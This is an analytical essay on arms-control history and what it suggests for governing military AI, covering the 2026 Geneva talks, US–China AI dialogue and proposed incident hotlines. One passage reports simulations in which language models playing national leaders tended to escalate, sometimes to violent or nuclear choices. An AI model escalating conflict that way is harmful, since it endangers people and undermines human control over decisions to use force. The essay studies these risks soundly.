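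Japan then built the Yamato-class battleships, the most powerful in the world, and worked hard to hide their guns and armor. Spies could detect a battleship much more easily than they could measure it. But the treaty ended because Japan's leaders no longer accepted a bargain that their predecessors had thought worthwhile, not because of secret battleships. Japan left openly, after giving two years' warning.

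### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of its stockpile, but only once a system of international control was working. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, own or manage every plant that could make material for bombs, and inspect other nuclear work. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

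The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, then settle most questions of enforcement.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories and put its bomb program under foreign control while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their monopoly and learned where Soviet nuclear sites were. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was making any.

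The two sides would not have been equal even if both had complied, because a state that destroys its weapons keeps what it learned by making them. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists had not yet built one.

The commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block that approach in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

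Historians disagree about whether either the American or the Soviet government wanted a deal. Baruch knew that the Soviet Union would object to losing its veto, and American forces began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after he spoke. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and he might not have accepted any plan that stopped it. We therefore can't tell from the failure whether better monitoring could have saved an agreement. But it does show that a race is hard to stop when one side already has the weapon, because the other side must either accept being behind or persuade its rival to disarm first.

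### Missile defenses and multiple warheads

Around 1970, the United States led the Soviet Union in anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, and in missiles that carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Multiple warheads help an attacker overwhelm such defenses. In 1972, the two governments strictly limited missile defenses, but they failed to stop multiple warheads.

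In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer used American records to explain the ABM Treaty. President Lyndon Johnson had wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defenses, but Richard Nixon came to office in 1969 committed to building some. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computers to produce far better defenses than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted a system called Safeguard, with 12 sites across the United States.

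In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that the United States would not get its 12 sites soon, while nothing prevented the Soviet Union from building as many as it liked. They began to support a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to roughly the number that Congress would allow the United States.

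Their later behavior suggests that they were still interested in a lead. When it seemed in 1970 that Congress might pay for more sites, they regretted the limits the administration had already proposed. By 1971 the Defense Department wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviet Union insisted on equality, and the treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, which the parties later reduced to one.

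Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported the treaty for a different reason. They thought missile defenses would make each side doubt that it could retaliate after an attack, which would speed up the arms race and make a first strike more tempting. Maurer describes these officials as seeking stability, and Laird and Packard as seeking advantage. A third group of arms control supporters sought disarmament, and by the 1980s many of them had come to value the treaty too.

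The officials who wanted an advantage got several concessions. Each side could keep testing missile defenses at agreed sites, do research on more advanced ones, and withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. A complete ban on missile defenses and tests would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard would rather accept a greater risk of Soviet cheating than lose the chance to develop better defenses later.

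A leading state may therefore sign an agreement because it expects the limits to bind its rival more than itself. Maurer gives several reasons why the rival might sign too. It might misjudge the terms, or its leader might need a success at home. The two sides might also gain in different ways, as the United States and Japan did in 1922, or hold different views of the future. There is better evidence of what American officials wanted than of Soviet motives, and the treaty's equal numbers show that a state seeking an advantage may not get it.

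The ABM Treaty also survived a serious violation. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of a country, facing outward. The Soviet Union didn't address the violation until 1989, but Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that this didn't end the treaty or prevent the two countries from negotiating the INF Treaty in the meantime. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, when it wanted to build wider defenses.

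### How the chance to limit multiple warheads passed

The United States first tested missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads in August 1968 and put them into service in 1970. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any. In April 1970, each side proposed a ban that suited its own position. The American proposal would have banned flight tests, which only the Soviet Union still badly needed, and required on-site inspections, which Soviet leaders opposed. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed tests, so the Soviet Union could have caught up technically.

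Satellites could count missile silos, as they did for SALT I, but couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. Radar could track flight tests, so a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles would have been easiest to verify before either side had tested them enough to trust them. By 1970 the United States was close to deploying them, and a Soviet official could reasonably have worried that the Americans would do so secretly.

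The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and began fielding it about two years later, ending an American lead of roughly five years. One missile with several warheads could threaten several silos, so the new weapon increased the reward for striking first. Soviet land-based missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s many American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their missile silos. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

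Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a fair ban in 1969, but differences between the two technologies help explain the outcomes. Missile defenses were expensive, of doubtful value and dependent on huge radars that took years to build. Multiple warheads were comparatively cheap, worked well and were hard to count. The START II treaty, signed in 1993, would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but it never came into force. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

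### Biological weapons

Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought the weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so their spread would mainly help weaker states.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

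The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a leak but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

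Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States had only pretended to stop. If so, the lack of inspections also harmed the Soviets, who had no reliable way to confirm that the Americans were complying. But the Soviet program also served the interests of the scientists and officers who ran it, and it is unclear whether American openness would have stopped them.

Verification failed more completely here than in any of the other cases, and the failure lasted almost two decades. Yet the treaty did not collapse, and the United States did not rebuild its own germ weapons when it learned of the cheating, because it didn't think it needed them. This complicates the idea that a weapon has the same military value for every state. The two states had similar nuclear arsenals, but one considered germ weapons nearly worthless while the other spent heavily on them.

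The convention still has no standing system of inspections. Daley points out that the same equipment can have peaceful and military uses. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He attributes the failure of later talks on verification partly to this overlap and partly to disputes about company secrets, defensive research and export controls.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, states adopted a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armed forces were close to making such weapons standard equipment. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser, which it dropped the same year, and a Chinese company had advertised a laser that could damage eyes.

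The rule covers only laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people whose eyesight is not aided by equipment such as a telescope. It does not limit a laser's power, so engineers can't evade the ban by finding another technical way to blind people. Armies may still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distances or disable sensors. They may also use "dazzlers", which blind a person only temporarily.

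Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on blinding lasers as a success so far. CNAS attributes this partly to how little armed forces lose by it, since dazzlers can also put soldiers out of action temporarily. CNAS admits that it isn't obvious why blinding an enemy should be worse than killing him, but the idea of permanent blindness disturbed people, and a clear line could be drawn. The success is real, but no army had to give up a weapon that it depended on or thought would win a war.

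### Which explanation fits best?

The table lists missile defenses and multiple warheads separately because their outcomes were so different.

| Weapon | Who led | Advantage expected | What rivals could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Germany | A breakthrough in the trenches | Use, but not stockpiles | Wide use in 1915–18, then restraint between major powers that could retaliate |
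| Capital ships | Britain in strength, the United States in building | Control of the seas | Numbers, by espionage | Limits until 1936 |
| Atomic bombs | United States | Superiority over any rival | Little without inspections | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Missile defenses | United States | Protection from attack | Sites and large radars | Limits until 2002 |
| Multiple warheads | United States | More targets per missile | Flight tests, but not warheads on missiles | No early limit, and a Soviet version in about five years |
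| Biological weapons | United States and Soviet Union both had programs | Mass killing without nuclear weapons | Very little | American restraint, large-scale Soviet cheating |
| Blinding lasers | United States and China had early versions | Disabling soldiers | Use, at least on a large scale | No known widespread use |

Lamberth and Scharre's framework fits most of these outcomes. States failed to agree in 1946 on controls for the atomic bomb, the weapon with the highest military value, while blinding lasers were easy to ban because their value was low. But this reasoning risks being circular. If armies don't use a weapon, people later conclude that it wasn't much use, and then cite that to explain why armies didn't use it. Gas might have a different reputation if Germany had used nerve agents on the beaches of Normandy.

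Capital ships and missile defenses are the best evidence that states will sometimes limit a weapon they value, if we judge each case by what officials believed before they accepted a limit, which is the fairer test. British, American and Japanese admirals all wanted more capital ships, and Laird and Packard thought missile defense would favor the United States. In both cases, political leaders overruled or outlasted the weapon's supporters because the weapons were expensive and faced opposition in the legislature.

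Even this test can't show which influence matters most, because there are few cases and several influences changed together. The naval treaty and the ABM Treaty both covered weapons that rivals could see, needed agreement from only a few powers, and came when Congress was unwilling to spend more. Either might have failed if it had lacked one of these conditions. CNAS studied many more attempts, but any such list misses limits that governments considered privately and never proposed.

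### What carries over to military AI

Tight budgets helped produce both of the agreements in which a state limited a weapon it valued. Military AI is different because companies already pay for much of the underlying research to sell civilian products. Congress could refuse to buy AI-guided drones, as it refused to pay for all of Safeguard, but this would not stop the models from improving. A state that expects to lose an arms race might still accept limits. Britain and Japan signed in 1922 partly because they thought the United States could outbuild them, and a country with fewer advanced chips might sign for the same reason. But Japan later resented the limits, which suggests that an agreement that keeps one side weaker may not last.

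The gas protocol needed no inspections, and states could make a similar promise not to be the first to use some kind of AI weapon, while keeping their own in reserve. That promise would be less useful if each side could plausibly deny breaking it. Soldiers know when an enemy has gassed them, but victims of a drone strike may not know whether a person or a program chose the target. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to work this out from the wreckage.

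The line would also be harder to draw for AI. Almost any soldier can understand "no gas," but people disagree about what counts as AI. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that states could define a banned weapon by its purpose instead of its technology. For instance, they might ban software designed to attack civilians, without having to define AI. But purpose is harder to verify in software. An engineer can examine the physical features of a laser built to blind people, whereas a program that finds people in a video image might guide either a rescue team or a weapon.

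Negotiators have often dealt with hidden features by limiting something visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest doing this with small drones that attack people. States could ban all armed drones below a certain size, whatever their software. If the ban covered only software, a state could install a forbidden version after the inspectors left, much faster than it could build a battleship or a missile. But a ban based on size would also cover ordinary piloted drones, which would be a large sacrifice for an army that relies on them as Ukraine's does.

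The failure to limit multiple warheads also suggests that states should agree on limits before testing is complete. It may already be too late for some AI-guided drones, which both sides of the war in Ukraine have been developing. States have more time to limit systems that nobody yet depends on. But Lamberth and Scharre warn that governments that believe AI is a "game-changing" technology may be unwilling to give up even those systems, whether or not the belief is correct.

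A deeper difference is what each side expects at the end of the race. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both superpowers accepting rough equality and their own vulnerability. A state that expected a lasting monopoly from AI would be more like the United States in 1946, and its rivals would have to decide whether to stop while they were behind. If leads in military AI last only months, the agreements of 1922 and 1972 are better precedents, because a government that expects its rival to catch up can gain from a limit on both.

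## What have governments agreed about military AI?

By December 2026, governments had accepted many principles for military AI, but they had not agreed to any legally binding limit specific to it or to any arrangement that lets one state inspect another's systems. By contrast, the naval treaty of 1922 and the missile agreements of 1972 set numerical limits on particular weapons. The general laws of war still bind armed forces whatever technology they use, and much of the diplomatic argument is about whether those laws are enough.

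| Agreement | Who joined | What it asks for | Legal force | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, but not China, Russia or India | Legal reviews, testing, a way to switch systems off | None | Meetings of members |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2023–25 | More than 150 states each time | Progress toward rules on autonomous weapons | None | None |
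| US–China statement, 2024 | The two presidents | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
| REAIM summit principles, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present, but not the United States or China | Human responsibility, testing, clear chains of command | None | None |
| Geneva experts' report, September 2026 | The states in the talks, by consensus | Enough human judgment and control to obey the laws of war | None of its own | Each state reviews its own weapons |
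| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Exchanges of views, a line for reporting incidents | None | None |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | The 128 parties to the convention | A draft text on autonomous weapons by 2028 | Undecided | Undecided |

### The Geneva talks

The broadest talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on excessively cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Its parties add rules for particular weapons in separate protocols, such as one banning blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

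The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts two years later. The group's instructions have changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines, so states that disagreed about a treaty could all accept this wording. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, calls it "a carefully crafted formula".

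The experts had only ten days of formal meetings a year from 2024 to 2026. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Meanwhile, the number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 by August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025, 2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

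### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026. It gives a working description of autonomous weapons, something the group had failed for years to agree on. Earlier that day, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the description depends on what a system can do rather than what its makers designed it for, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. The experts had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose, like the one in the blinding-laser ban.

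Because the description isn't based on purpose, a state can't exempt a weapon by claiming that its purpose is harmless. But the description also covers more weapons than a purpose-based one would, and a software update could make a drone fit it overnight.

The description also leaves room for argument. It covers a weapon if the people planning the attack name only a class of targets and the software decides which ones to hit, but not if they have picked out a specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation. After the strike at Zaporizhzhia, Russia could say that its operator had picked the targets by choosing the gas station, and Ukraine could answer that the software had picked them.

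The report calls for control and human judgment to ensure that armed forces obey the law, and for measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The United States and Russia weakened earlier drafts by forcing the removal of a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), another summary from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the two countries removed requirements for systems to work predictably and reliably, and for states to consider ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

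The public record supports much of this account. Before the report was adopted, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quoted diplomats who said that both countries were proposing late deletions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* provides a machine transcript of what delegates said when they met again the following week. Brazil complained that all earlier drafts had mentioned reliability and predictability. Austria said that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

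### What each side wanted

The same transcript shows how much governments disagreed before the November conference. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons had big advantages, including a lower risk of the harm that the laws of war are meant to prevent. It wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control its weapons.

The United States praised the report and asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that the United States preferred something like guidelines over a treaty. The United States had also formally asked at least six countries to support its position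 on the draft.

India warned against stigmatizing new technology or hindering legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security conditions. It wanted the experts to keep deliberating. In a much shorter statement, China supported continuing to develop rules and taking a next step acceptable to everyone, but it did not say whether those rules should be binding.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it only continued its discussions. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but doubted a treaty would be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out.

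### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened on November 16, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

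*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its main provisions as disputed. The proposed "protocol" then became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

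Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him informally. But the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the central point in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate".

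The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The parties will then decide its legal status, again by consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a binding text (ICRC, 2026). Still, requiring the experts to produce the instrument itself is a small advance on the instructions of 2021 and 2023.

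### Agreements outside Geneva

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no state can veto its resolutions, but the resolutions aren't binding. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. In 2024, a second resolution, which set up consultations in New York, passed by 166 votes to 3.

The United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the third, in 2025. Russia opposed all three. The third resolution urged the Geneva group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, and 156 states voted for it in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

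The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review new systems for legality, test them throughout their service life, train the people who use them and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, not just weapons. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before other countries joined in November 2023. The endorsing states have met to compare their practices, but nobody inspects whether they do what they said they would.

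The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35, but the United States and China were not.

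The principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, and states were to share information about their oversight only where national security allowed. Some delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries reluctant to sign. But the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma between governments and their adversaries.

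### What the United States and China have told each other

The clearest US–Chinese commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the official American account of their meeting. The commitment is narrow, since it would allow software to find targets or interpret warnings as long as a person made the final decision. It is also hard to check, because neither country would show the other its launch procedures.

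President Donald Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026. Lonergan (2026) compares the two official accounts of the meeting in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The United States announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control", without limiting that requirement to nuclear weapons.

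Lonergan points out that the dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's work on AI. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and officials afterwards described more agreement than the written accounts did. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account again called for human control of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

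If Bessent described the conversation accurately, this promise was much broader than the 2024 one. But without a text, nobody can say what it requires. For example, an officer takes part in the decision whether they approve a long list of targets suggested by software or spend an hour checking each one.

### What the same governments are building

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a Pentagon directive that the Biden administration revised in 2023. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many new systems. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days. 谭 reported that the government had not published one by late September, and that the existing directive contained several provisions similar to those deleted in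 Geneva. American diplomats were thus resisting international wording that resembled their own country's rules, which the Pentagon was rewriting.

Other Pentagon plans put speed first. Under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, officials are to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where AI does not quite do what its users intend. According to DefenseScoop, a Pentagon memo dated November 30 schedules a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating on October 1, 2027. The command would combine the armed forces' separate drone programs. The memo came nine days after the decision in Geneva, although planning for the command must have started earlier.

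China also plans to rely heavily on military AI. Its armed forces have for years described their goal as "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI supports everything from intelligence to command. They showed uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But the government warned in a 2021 position paper, also quoted by Lonergan, that military AI could worsen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Leaders may believe both that AI is dangerous and that they need more of it than their rivals.

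### Do states resist limits because they expect an advantage?

The record appears to fit that claim. The United States, Russia and Israel all make or use weapons with some autonomy and oppose binding rules. Le Poidevin reported that India and Turkey, a major drone exporter, supported the American preference for guidelines. By contrast, most of the seven states that proposed negotiations have small armed forces, and Panama has no army. Trump has also plainly expressed a belief in a decisive advantage, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

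But a state can value a weapon without expecting to be first. Military value explains Russia's position better than first-mover advantage does. Russia is well behind the United States and China in AI, so it can hardly count on a lasting lead, but it is fighting a war in which autonomous drones can get past jamming. Under RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a leader and a follower would both resist limits, but they would also do so if both simply found the weapons useful.

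Some states also don't fit the pattern. France has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, yet it told the September meeting that the next mandate could be for negotiations. Ukraine endorsed the principles at A Coruña while testing its own autonomous drones, although it gave up little because the principles are non-binding. Pakistan, unlike its rival India, has called for a ban since 2013. Pakistan may expect to lose an arms race with India, much as Britain and Japan expected to lose one with the United States in 1921.

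The American reversal at the General Assembly is hard to explain by expected advantage alone. AI improved between the 2024 and 2025 votes, but the United States also got a new president who distrusts international oversight. South Korea's East Asia Institute attributed the September deletions partly to that distrust and partly to Russian suspicion of Western-led rules, according to the Chinese site ifeng, whose report shares Xinhua's headline, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). The Trump administration doesn't object to all diplomacy on AI, since it agreed to talks with China, but those talks impose no limits.

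Both governments say existing law is enough. They may be sincere, since that law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. But Brazil complained that the final report fell short even of existing law, which prohibits weapons whose effects people can't anticipate or limit. A state satisfied with the law should have little trouble restating it. A reasonable objection is that words like "predictable" might set a new standard when applied to AI. Turkey made a similar point on September 4, when it insisted that "must" in the report referred only to obligations each state already had.

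Disagreement over definitions is now less of an obstacle to negotiations than it was. After the experts agreed on a working description in September, the United States called this a breakthrough but still opposed a negotiating mandate in November. Definitions matter more for China. In a 2022 working paper, it called weapons unacceptable only if they are lethal, work entirely without people, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what their makers expect. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China could support a ban on it and still build almost everything it plans to.

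The United States and Russia hardly mentioned doubts about verification in their September statements, although monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The theory could still be right, because a government that rejects a limit doesn't have to explain how anyone would check it. Turkey did raise the matter when it told the experts that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data, which inspectors of an autonomous weapon would probably want to see.

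## What cooperation is feasible while rivals compete?

Turkey's objection to sharing source code would rule out some agreements on military AI, but others don't require states to share it. The verification an agreement needs depends largely on what a state could gain by breaking it. Rivals can open a hotline without inspections, but limiting what their AI can do would require monitoring that they have not yet built.

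| Measure | Advantage a state gives up | How a rival would see cheating | Secrets at risk | Who must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building | Almost none | An unanswered call or a missing notice | Few | Two rivals |
| Rules on behavior | Little for nuclear launch, more for attacks on command networks | By its effects, sometimes too late | Which networks matter most | Mainly the nuclear powers |
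| Limits on capability | Possibly a great deal | Inspections, chip records, satellites | Models, code, military weaknesses | Every state that could build the capability |
| Reducing the reward for moving first | Mostly money | There is no promise to break | Only what a state chooses to reveal | One state can start alone |

### What a hotline and naval rules achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to send, decode and translate. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose a teletype over a telephone because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give leaders time to think.

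The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin that American aircraft were flying out only to help the ship. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel kept fighting, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. The hotline cleared up one possible misunderstanding, but it didn't stop either leader from making threats, and nobody can show that it prevented a war.

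A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also had to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. China has never been a party to the agreement.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed each other. In 1967, for example, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Under the agreement, ships following a rival's fleet had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and aircraft could not simulate attacks on them. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

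By commonly quoted figures, serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s, after the two countries signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Relations between them also improved in those years, so the agreement may explain only part of the drop. It also did not prevent Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in 1988, in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

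The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain knows at once if another ship has nearly rammed his own. Neither navy gave up any ships, and a captain gained very little by breaking the rules.

### How an AI incident channel could work

Before the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published their own proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both were members of an expert dialogue between the two countries. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Jiang wanted a military hotline just for AI. If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other country might mistake the response for an attack and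 retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

Officials would have to agree beforehand on which incidents to report, know that a call was real, and have permission to answer it. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, addressed the first two requirements in a response to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He proposed a shared list of types of failure, standard procedures for reporting unintended effects, and text or voice checks to catch AI-generated impersonators.

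The hardest part of crisis communication may be getting permission to answer. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, argues that Chinese officials don't want to talk until top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. On the American side, it is less clear who should answer, because several agencies share the work on AI, while China's Foreign Ministry handles it in its arms control department.

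Even a prompt call may not establish who was responsible. Sisson separates technical failures, such as an error in a model, from deliberate use by a government, but the victim sees only what the system did. An attacker can route an operation through another country's servers. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so the victim can't identify the user by recognizing the model. Aldmark might not know what its own agents had done, and if it had ordered the attack, it would have a strong reason to claim the attack was an accident.

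Aldmark's explanation is more believable if Aldmark also does something an attacker would not want to do, such as shutting down its agents or telling Brenn how to remove them from its network.

### Rules on behavior

Sisson and Jiang also proposed rules about what AI may do. Sisson would let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure, so an attack would still be allowed if a person ordered it. Jiang would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and health care. Kahl's rule is broader and would bar each country from using AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command at all.

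A government gives up very little by promising to keep AI out of the launch decision, since few leaders want to hand that decision to anyone else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* (Fujimoto and Benz) adds a reason for caution by describing simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, but some of the escalations were sudden, which would worry either side.

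A ban on attacking command networks requires states to give up more. In a war, a state might want to cut those networks to stop missiles from launching, or because they also carry orders to ordinary forces. A state that hoped to win by a disarming first strike would have to abandon part of its plan.

Some rules of this kind are easy to check because they cover what a system does instead of its software. Brenn can't read the code that steers Aldmark's robot patrol boat, but its sailors can see whether the boat keeps its distance. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other ships, perhaps including clear signals before they use force. This would extend the 1972 approach to ships without crews. Kahl would also require a person to approve any use of weapons in routine encounters between American and Chinese forces. That is harder to check, because a rival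 would see the shot but not whether a person approved it.

AI's role in a nuclear launch decision would leave even less observable evidence. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, points out that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems is little more than formal approval. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavski (2025) want governments to work out how much human control they require and to set clear limits on AI in nuclear and related systems, which the United States and China have not done.

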